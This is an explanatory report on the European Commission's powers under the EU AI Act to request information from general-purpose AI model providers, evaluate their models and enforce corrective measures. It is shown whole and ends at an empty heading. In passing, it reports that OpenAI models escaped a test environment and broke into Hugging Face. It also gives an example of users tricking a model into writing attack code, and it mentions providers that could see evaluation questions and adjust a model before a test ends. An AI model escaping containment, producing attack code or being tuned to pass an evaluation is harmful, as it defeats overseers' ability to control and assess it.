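# The European Commission's powers to request and enforce measures from providers of general-purpose AI models

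## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and who enforces them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI products, banning some uses and setting requirements for others classed as high-risk, and authorities in the member states do most of the enforcement. Chapter V covers the large general-purpose models on which many of those products run, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces those rules itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the companies that make these models, test the models, request corrections up to withdrawal from the market, and fine companies that refuse. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that these powers reach any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever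 it is headquartered, and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms in scope.

The EU amended the Act shortly before those powers began. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the "Digital Omnibus"), became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended text.

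### Models, systems and the firms behind them

Nearly all the enforcement rules depend on the difference between a model and a system. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In practice, people use the system, which combines a model with an interface and whatever else makes it a working product.

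A company might train a large language model and offer the public a chatbot that runs on it. A bank might then buy access to the same model and use it to build a system that scores loan applicants. The chatbot and the scoring system are separate AI systems that use the same model. The company is the provider of the model because it developed the model and placed it on the EU market under its own name, and it is also the provider of the chatbot. A firm that has someone else do the development but markets the result as its own is also a provider, whether or not it charges. The bank is the provider of the scoring system because it puts the system into service under its own name, and the deployer because it uses the system in its business. The bank is also a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a firm that integrates a model into an AI system.

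An "operator" is any firm with duties for an AI system: a provider, deployer, importer, distributor, product manufacturer or authorised representative. So the bank is an operator. The company is an operator for its chatbot and a model provider for its model, and different enforcement rules apply to each role.

The model rules still apply to a company that sells only finished products built on its own model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules treats a model as placed on the market when the provider first makes it available through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an application. It also counts internal use if the model is essential for a product or service supplied to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The company in the example would therefore still be a model provider if it stopped selling access to its model and sold only the chatbot.

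The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on the model. For example, a dangerous capability in a model may appear in every product that runs on it. A harm that a small, weak model could cause just as well is not a systemic risk under this definition, even if it is grave.

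### What a model provider must do

Article 53 places four main duties on providers of general-purpose models. The provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the European Commission, this documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must also make a separate set of documents available to downstream firms, without waiting for an official to ask. A bank that must answer for its scoring system, for example, needs to know what the underlying model can and cannot do.

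The other two duties concern training material. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' reservations against text and data mining of their works. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office. Article 53 adds a general obligation to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

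Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint, in writing, an authorised representative established in the EU before placing a model on the market. The representative verifies that the provider has drawn up the documentation and fulfilled its duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, and answers the AI Office's questions. The AI Office may address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it, so it has a contact in the EU even if the provider has no office there. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

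Providers of models with systemic risk carry further duties under Article 55:

- evaluating the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave badly;
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- recording serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and reporting them to the AI Office without undue delay;
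- protecting the model and the physical infrastructure around it against cyberattack.

Open-source developers are exempt from some duties. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes public the model's weights (the numbers set during training), architecture and usage information, does not have to keep the documentation for authorities, prepare the documentation for downstream firms or appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

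### The computing thresholds

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no numerical threshold. The European Commission set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. It is based on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as the compute typically needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset.

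The figure is only an indication. A smaller model may qualify if it is general enough, and a larger one may fall outside the definition. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which is too narrow to qualify regardless of its compute. The firm also notes that the Commission's preliminary approach set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that interprets the Act differently should be ready to defend its interpretation.

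The Act itself sets the compute threshold for systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the guideline figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will be met, which can be before training has finished. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

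Compute is only a proxy for capability, so the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the threshold in the Act was still 10^25 at the end of July.

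A bank that retrains a general-purpose model on its own lending records becomes a model provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the bank would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP of its own. A bank may well not know the original figure. For that case, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model as a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. A firm that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

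### The code of practice

Articles 53 and 55 are brief and may leave a provider unsure how much testing or documentation is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to clarify this. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, in a process with more than 1,400 participants. The chapters on transparency and copyright address all providers of general-purpose models, while the third chapter, on safety and security, addresses only providers of models with systemic risk.

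Signing the code of practice is voluntary. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta declined in July 2025. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act, but must show the Commission by other adequate means that they fulfil them. For signatories, the Commission promises to focus on whether they keep to the code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises, but signing does not give them immunity. Under the Act, only a European harmonised standard, a technical norm adopted for the purpose, creates a presumption that a provider complies. Until such a standard appears, providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still question that demonstration.

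### Who enforces the rules, and since when

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities check AI systems, with some exceptions. In the example, a national financial supervisor would normally be responsible for the bank's scoring system, while the AI Office supervises the model and, under separate powers, the company's own chatbot. A national authority that needs something from the model's maker can ask the Commission to use its powers.

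This arrangement makes the power supranational because the Commission deals directly with the firm. It sends its request to the company that made the model, evaluates the answer and, if necessary, fines the company, all without first needing a national regulator to adopt a decision. National authorities describe the same division. For example, *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, names the European AI Office as the supervisor. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and every reference to the Office in the text counts as a reference to the Commission.

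The duties took effect a year before the powers to enforce them. Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. The articles on supervision are in a different chapter, which began to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, and the legislature expressly delayed the article on fines until the same day. During that year, the European Commission offered to work with signatories of the code and promised not to fault them if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

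Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that released one model in spring 2025 and another that autumn therefore has to comply fully today only for the newer one. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring has even longer, because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and since the Digital Omnibus the requirements for such systems apply only from 2 December 2027.

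The Commission's powers over model providers form a sequence, although it need not go through every step, since refusal of an information request can itself lead to a fine:

1. Information: the Commission requests the provider's documentation, or anything further that it needs to assess compliance (Article 91).
2. Evaluation: the AI Office tests the model, or independent experts do so for the Commission, if the information is insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate (Article 92).
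3. Measure: the Commission requests a corrective step, which may go as far as withdrawing the model (Article 93).
4. Fine: the Commission imposes a penalty of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

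## Why the Commission supervises model providers directly

The AI Act explains only briefly why the Commission is in charge of supervising model providers. *Recital 162* justifies the arrangement as a way to make better use of centralised expertise and synergies at EU level. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and explain them without creating duties. The neighbouring recitals and the legal and policy literature give the other reasons.

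Many AI systems may run on one model, so a flaw in the model is best corrected in the model itself, and only the company that made it has the information and access to do so. This is a reason to supervise these companies, but a national authority could do that. The case for supervision by the Commission also depends on the claims that separate national decisions on the same model would split the EU's single market, and that too few people are able to test advanced models for that expertise to be spread over 27 countries.

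### How lawmakers chose central supervision

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 left supervision largely to the member states. It provided for a European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission, in which national and Commission representatives would coordinate their work. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), an early analysis, noted that the draft created no independent agency. The draft also had no rules for general-purpose models. According to *Which Governance for AI?*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, the rise of models such as ChatGPT exposed that gap while the EU institutions were still debating which authorities, and how many, should govern AI.

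The European Parliament's two lead negotiators then proposed replacing the Board with an independent AI Office that would have its own legal personality, funding and staff. In *The case for an EU AI Agency*, DIGITAL SME welcomed the idea on behalf of small and medium-sized technology firms. Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 kept the independent office but left most enforcement to national authorities.

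Some governments wanted lighter rules for models. Brussels Signal's *French AI push will cost €5 billion a year, report finds* (2024) reported that the French government had insisted on changes to the bill to keep French AI development independent. When Mistral, the country's leading model developer, later signed a deal with Microsoft, an insider described members of the European Parliament as "furious". The dispute concerned model makers' duties, not who should enforce them, but a central supervisor would have had little to enforce without binding duties.

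Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached agreement in December 2023. ERA Portal Austria (2024) described the AI Office as Parliament's idea of governance at EU level rather than by the member states. The Commission offered to house the office itself, citing synergies with other regulations, and established it by a decision of 24 January 2024. Parliament thus got EU-level supervision of models, but not the independent body its negotiators had proposed.

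### Correcting a flaw at its source

Suppose users can trick the company's model into writing working attack code. The chatbot has the same weakness, and so may every other product that runs on the model. A national authority could order one downstream firm to add a filter, but the other products would stay exposed until someone found the problem in each of them. If the company retrains the model, everyone who uses the new version gets the fix. According to a commentary in the European Business Review, when model makers disclose too little, the European firms that build on their "black-box" models bear the burden of doing so responsibly.

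But some harms arise only when a model is used. The bank in the earlier example chooses the lending records it feeds into its scoring system, the minimum score for a loan, and whether staff may overrule the result. If the system treats applicants from one district unfairly because of the bank's own records, changing the model will not fix the problem, and the model's provider may never learn of it.

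ChatGPT raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a paper on the overlap by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface. She considers the Digital Services Act the main framework for risks from the service's design and use, such as those to elections and minors. But that law does not govern how companies build or train models, so the AI Act is still needed for model-level duties. The main gap she finds is between the Commission's own teams, and she advises them to connect their risk assessments.

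There are therefore limits to what supervising model makers can achieve, but the objection does not show that such supervision is misplaced. The AI Act leaves the bank's lending policy to the authority that supervises the bank's system, and does not make the company answer for it.

Harm can also occur before a model reaches the market. Article 2 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, excludes research, testing and development before release from its scope. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Uuk's summary of New York Times reporting, this exclusion made enforcement unclear in the case of the breach. National authorities applying the same law would face the same problem.

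### Who holds the information

Under Recital 161, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks access to information about the underlying model may ask the AI Office for help. For example, a financial supervisor investigating a bank's credit-scoring system can inspect the bank's records and lending rules, but it cannot get the model's training data or the model provider's safety test results from the bank, because the bank does not have them.

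A model's maker has less exclusive control once the weights are published. Anyone who downloads them can test the model at length and retrain it without asking the maker, and the maker cannot alter copies already downloaded. Even with a closed model, a downstream firm can limit some faults by filtering outputs or switching off functions. But the records of training and internal testing normally stay with the maker, and an authority needs them to find out why a flaw arose and whether the maker knew of it. An authority therefore has good reason to demand information from the makers of open models, but less reason to rely on them for the remedy.

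The Act could have made the member state where a model provider or its authorised representative is established responsible for supervision, rather than the Commission.

### One decision for the whole market

Under the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one national authority takes the lead on a company with operations in several countries. For many large technology companies, that is the Irish authority. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that central enforcement of the model rules avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement. Critics of the GDPR system say some national authorities have been inconsistent and have too few resources.

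Coordination between national authorities might reduce these problems, but the AI Board, where the member states' representatives meet, can only advise. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compare it with its counterpart under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board, which can settle disputes between national authorities through binding decisions. That power proved important in disagreements over the Irish authority's handling of big technology companies. For AI systems, if one national authority objects to a measure that another has taken, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified, under Article 81 of the Act. If 27 authorities had supervised models under the same procedure, the Commission would still have had to resolve their disagreements, but only after one of them had acted.

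Such a disagreement arose in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT and, as Novelli and colleagues note, its counterparts elsewhere in the EU did not. If national authorities could withdraw models, a bank in Milan might lose the model behind its scoring system while a competitor in Vienna kept it, at least until the Commission decided.

The Italian case offers limited support for central supervision, because the Italian authority acted against a chatbot under data protection law, which the AI Act leaves intact. It could therefore take a similar decision today, regardless of the Commission's view of the model. Central supervision prevents conflicting decisions under the AI Act's rules for models, but authorities can still reach conflicting decisions under other laws that affect a model.

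Having several authorities also has an advantage, because if one misses a danger or chooses not to act, another may step in. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, judged the AI Act's institutional resilience adequate partly for this reason. But this reasoning applies only to the rules on AI systems. The AI Office has what the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls "sole authority" over the rules on models, so no other authority can step in if the Commission does not act.

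The Act tries to make it harder for the Commission to overlook a problem. Under recital 162, market surveillance authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate, and downstream providers can complain to it. Under the European Commission's *Recital 163*, the scientific panel can send a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced another channel, for whistleblowers who work with model providers. None of these channels allows another body to act in the Commission's place.

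*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Commission must still coordinate EU-wide measures with national authorities, for instance when the measures require coercion on a member state's territory.

### Pooling scarce expertise

An authority needs specialists to test whether an advanced model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and Novelli and colleagues describe the public sector as competing for them with some of the best-funded private companies in the world. Many member states had trouble with much simpler preparations. By early 2025, only three of the 27 had designated both of the national authorities that the Act requires, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and 14 had designated none by the relevant deadline. In August 2026, the European Commission still wrote that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating these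 authorities and giving them enough resources.

Some national authorities have expertise that Brussels lacks. Banks have used machine-learning models for decades, and Novelli and colleagues credit banking supervisors with long experience in testing them, at least since the 2008 financial crisis. A specialist in language models may not know which errors matter in a loan decision. The Act therefore lets such authorities continue to supervise systems in their own sectors. Under Recital 161, national authorities should also cooperate with the AI Office when they evaluate a general-purpose system that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose. The Digital Omnibus has somewhat weakened this arrangement by extending central supervision to more AI systems. The Council of the EU described the change as covering a large number of systems built on general-purpose models.

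A harder question is whether the AI Office has enough people. The published figures differ because they count different units at different times:

- Before the powers began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit.
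- In late July 2026, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people.
- Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined figure of 71 for two units, one responsible for regulation and compliance and the other for the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expected about 40 more posts in these units during 2027.
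- In late September the New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit.

According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills all the new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027.

Recruitment is slow, and money alone will not fix that. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that staff must be EU citizens and that the office is under pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small in any case.

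A shortage of specialists is also a reason to keep them together. If the Commission divided the 40 people in the safety unit equally among the member states, each country would get one or two. *Recital 164*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the AI Office to have independent experts carry out evaluations, and the scientific panel has 60 members. But Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models even smaller than the AI Office's own staff.

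Limited equipment also constrains the Commission. In September 2026 it was still building secure environments for testing advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a report in a German trade publication. Until these are ready, it has to rely more on what providers tell it and on others' test facilities.

The scarcity of expertise is a good reason to centralise testing, but centralising it does not ensure that the central authority can do enough. Novelli and colleagues point out that Article 70 requires national authorities to have adequate staff, money and infrastructure, and member states to report on this every two years. The law gives the AI Office no equivalent guarantee.

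### A political body as supervisor

The AI Office has no legal personality. It is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, whose management plan guides the office's priorities and resources. The office prepares binding decisions, but the Commission takes them. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls the office a "quasi-agency", with some discretion in practice but no formal independence.

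The office also has to promote the industry it supervises. Its missions include supporting the rapid development of trustworthy AI and improving the EU's competitiveness, according to Novelli and colleagues. ERA Portal Austria reported that the Commission announced the office as part of a package to help European start-ups and smaller firms develop models. These two roles need not conflict in every case, but an official considering a restriction on a European model would have reasons to hesitate.

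Foreign pressure is a more obvious danger. The Commission negotiates trade agreements for the EU, and many of the leading model providers are American. If it restricted an American model, the United States might retaliate against European exports unrelated to AI. The same commissioners would then have to consider both the model's risks and the exporters' losses. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not yet decided whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical harm it might do. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like.

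The EU treaties offer some protection, because they forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government and allow companies to challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU courts. The Commission's record under other digital laws is also evidence that it will confront American companies. etailment reported that the Commission had fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the conduct of the largest online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, Christoph recalls, it opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, although none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Virkkunen said in autumn 2026 that the EU would keep enforcing its AI rules despite Washington's opposition to international regulation. The Commission therefore sometimes acts despite pressure, but cases that it dropped or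 softened because of pressure might never become public.

Secrecy makes the problem harder to detect. EU institutions can refuse access to documents whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, and Novelli and colleagues worry that this broad exception could hide much of the AI Office's work. They recommend that the Commission interpret the exception narrowly.

National supervision would probably not make enforcement more independent. A single member state has less leverage than the EU in a dispute with a large trading partner, and it may depend on the companies it supervises for jobs and tax revenue. France's efforts on behalf of its own developers in 2023 suggest that a government might protect a national champion under investigation. If independence is the aim, an EU agency is the better alternative.

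### An independent agency and the Meroni doctrine

Novelli and colleagues suggest turning the AI Office into a decentralised agency with its own legal identity, like the European Food Safety Authority and the European Medicines Agency. It would have a defined mission and more freedom from the Commission's political agenda, and it could issue binding decisions, subject to appeal. In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, Pavlidis also revisits whether the EU needs a stronger agency for AI.

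An agency might become isolated from the rest of the EU's institutions or pursue aims of its own. It could also interpret its task narrowly to limit its workload, for instance by covering only "pure AI" and not tools that combine AI with other components. Novelli and colleagues reply that EU agencies tend to keep close ties to the Commission department responsible for their field, and that regular evaluations or parallel units inside the Commission could keep an agency in check. But closer ties to the Commission would reduce the independence the EU gains by creating an agency.

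EU law also limits the powers an agency may have. The rule goes back to *Meroni v High Authority*, a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority, the Commission's forerunner in the European Coal and Steel Community, had entrusted a levy scheme for scrap metal to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested the payments demanded of it. The Court held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly supervise their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion so wide that it amounts to making economic policy, because this would transfer political choices to a body that the treaties do not make responsible for them.

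The Court applied the doctrine less strictly in 2014, in case C-270/12, *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*. An EU regulation had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to restrict short selling in an emergency. Short sellers typically sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The United Kingdom argued that the power involved too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had not dealt with the threat adequately. ESMA also had to consult other bodies and review its measures regularly. Unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, ESMA was a public body created by the EU legislature, and the EU courts could review its decisions.

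After this judgment, an AI agency could very probably demand documents and test models, since the law can define both tasks closely. Withdrawing a widely used model from the whole EU market would be more contentious. The agency would have to weigh an uncertain danger to the public against the losses of every firm that depends on the model, which comes closer to the policy choices that *Meroni* reserves to the institutions. To protect such a power from legal challenge, the legislature would have to specify in some detail when the agency may use it, as it did for ESMA, and this is difficult for a technology whose dangers are hard to foresee. Under the treaties, only the Commission can adopt delegated acts, so it would still control changes to the compute threshold for systemic risk.

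The delegation problem does not arise when the Commission is the supervisor, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and the legislature has not delegated anything to an outside body. This was a practical advantage of the Commission's offer to house the office, but recital 162 does not mention it or show that *Meroni* was the deciding reason.

A common compromise is for an agency to assess the evidence and for the Commission to decide. For new medicines, the European Medicines Agency gives a scientific opinion, and the Commission grants or refuses the marketing authorisation for the whole EU. An AI agency could similarly test a model and publish its opinion on whether the model should stay on the market. The Commission could still disagree for political reasons, but it would have to do so in public.

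## How the Commission gathers evidence: information requests and model evaluations

Before the Commission asks a company to correct or withdraw a model, it will normally have read the company's documents and may have tested the model itself. Articles 89 to 92 of the AI Act cover this stage. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) (the "Implementing Regulation") sets out the practical rules for testing. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request documents and test models without first opening formal proceedings.

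### Monitoring and complaints

Article 89, in the copy on ai-act-law.eu, allows the AI Office to take "the necessary actions" to monitor model providers, including whether they adhere to the code of practice. The office does not need a complaint or a suspicion to act. Anyone can see some breaches, such as a company's failure to publish a summary of its training material. In August 2026, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

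Other breaches are visible mainly to the firms that build on a model, and Article 89 gives these downstream providers a right to complain. A complaint must name a contact point at the model's provider, describe the facts, identify the relevant rules and explain why the complainant thinks the provider broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, on a signed form in any official EU language. The complainant must also explain why it counts as a downstream provider. The bank in the earlier example would qualify, but a customer whose loan it refused would not. The Commission's separate *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone, but only for complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

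A downstream firm may hesitate to complain about a company whose model it needs. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, warned that the company could retaliate by worsening access, raising prices or ending the service. It asked for an explicit rule that the complainant's identity is confidential unless the Commission gives reasons for disclosing it. The Implementing Regulation contains no such rule, but it protects confidential information in general, and the Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially. The company may still be able to guess who complained from the questions it receives, especially if few firms use its model for the purpose in question. Anonymous reports are possible only through the whistleblower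 tool, which is for individuals with a professional connection to a provider or deployer. A bank therefore cannot use the tool, although one of its employees might be eligible.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Office can also learn of a danger from the scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Sixty is the maximum under the panel's founding rules (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, 2025). The panel should include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries, so up to 12 can come from elsewhere.

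During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise that independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The secretariat publishes these declarations.

According to *Article 90* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the scientific panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. An alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to designate the model, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. Every alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a contact point at the provider.

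Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority of the panel must approve it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The majority requirement protects companies from alerts based on a single expert's suspicions, but it may be slow in an emergency because members have other jobs and meet only occasionally. The panel's rules of procedure can reduce the delay by allowing a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object.

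Once an alert is complete, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers or close the matter. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert is not complete until the panel supplies it. If the office decides to use its powers, it must first inform the AI Board, and a rapporteur and two other panel members advise the Commission on the next steps.

The panel cannot itself demand documents from a company. If a rapporteur needs information for one of the panel's tasks, a third of the members can authorise a request to the AI Office, which decides whether the Commission should ask the company. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the reply. The panel has also helped less formally. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, reported that members had contributed questions to information requests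 sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. It did not mention any alert.

### What the Commission can ask for

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The provider may therefore have to write new answers as well as hand over existing files. A request might cover training compute records, the results of internal safety tests or the provider's account of a serious incident.

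The main limit on the Commission's power under Article 91 is that any additional information it requests must be necessary. It could not, for example, collect a company's price plans out of general interest in the market. Even with this limit, open-source developers exempt from keeping documentation can face questions about their remaining duties, such as the copyright policy.

The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not specify how long the company has to answer. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission must take account of the interests involved, and the company can ask for an extension before the deadline if it gives good reasons.

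The provider or its authorised representative must supply the information the Commission requests. A lawyer may send the reply, but the provider remains fully responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. This can save both sides work, for instance if the office does not yet know which records exist. The office does not have to offer a dialogue, and taking part does not protect a provider from a later request. An invitation to a dialogue also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission may impose a fine.

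The weakness of an information request is that the company produces the evidence. It decides which tests to run before release and how to describe the results. An official reading the report may not notice what the testers failed to try.

### When the AI Office may test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
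- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

The Commission can evaluate a model to assess compliance only if it has first requested information and what it received is insufficient. The Act does not define "insufficient". The word clearly covers a reply that leaves out half of what the Commission requested, but it can also cover a complete and honest reply that does not settle whether the provider complies, for instance because the provider never ran the relevant test.

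The Commission can investigate systemic risk without first requesting information, but only for models with systemic risk. The panel may send an alert about any general-purpose model it suspects of posing an EU-level risk. If the panel warned of a model outside the systemic-risk class, the Commission would have to designate it as a model with systemic risk before investigating that risk, or else request information and test the model for compliance.

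In both cases the AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates the model. This lets the member states comment on the evaluation but not veto it. The Act does not require the office to consult the Board before an ordinary information request.

To evaluate a model, the Commission may request access to it through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. As with information requests, the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider to ask about internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk.

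### What access can include

Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to specify in a decision which technical means, tools and components it wants, on what conditions and by when. The decision can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without them, a company might grant access through a connection so slow that a test of several thousand questions would take months. The company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

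The regulation lists the possible forms of access without defining them. In ordinary technical use, they would allow an evaluator to do roughly the following:

- **Programming interface:** send questions to the model and read its answers, much as a paying customer does.
- **Source code:** read the programs that train or run the model.
- **Weights:** study the model's internal calculations, or retrain it briefly to see whether an ability that seemed absent appears.
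- **Hosting infrastructure:** examine the servers on which the model runs and the protections around them.
- **System state:** look at what the model is working with in the middle of a task, change it, and observe the effect.

The list also includes "internal access", and it is not exhaustive. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" but is "not limited to" them. It must, however, be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model gives accurate answers in Finnish has little use for the weights.

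The Commission may also require the company to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With logging on, the company could see the test questions and adjust the model before the evaluation ends.

### Who carries out the tests

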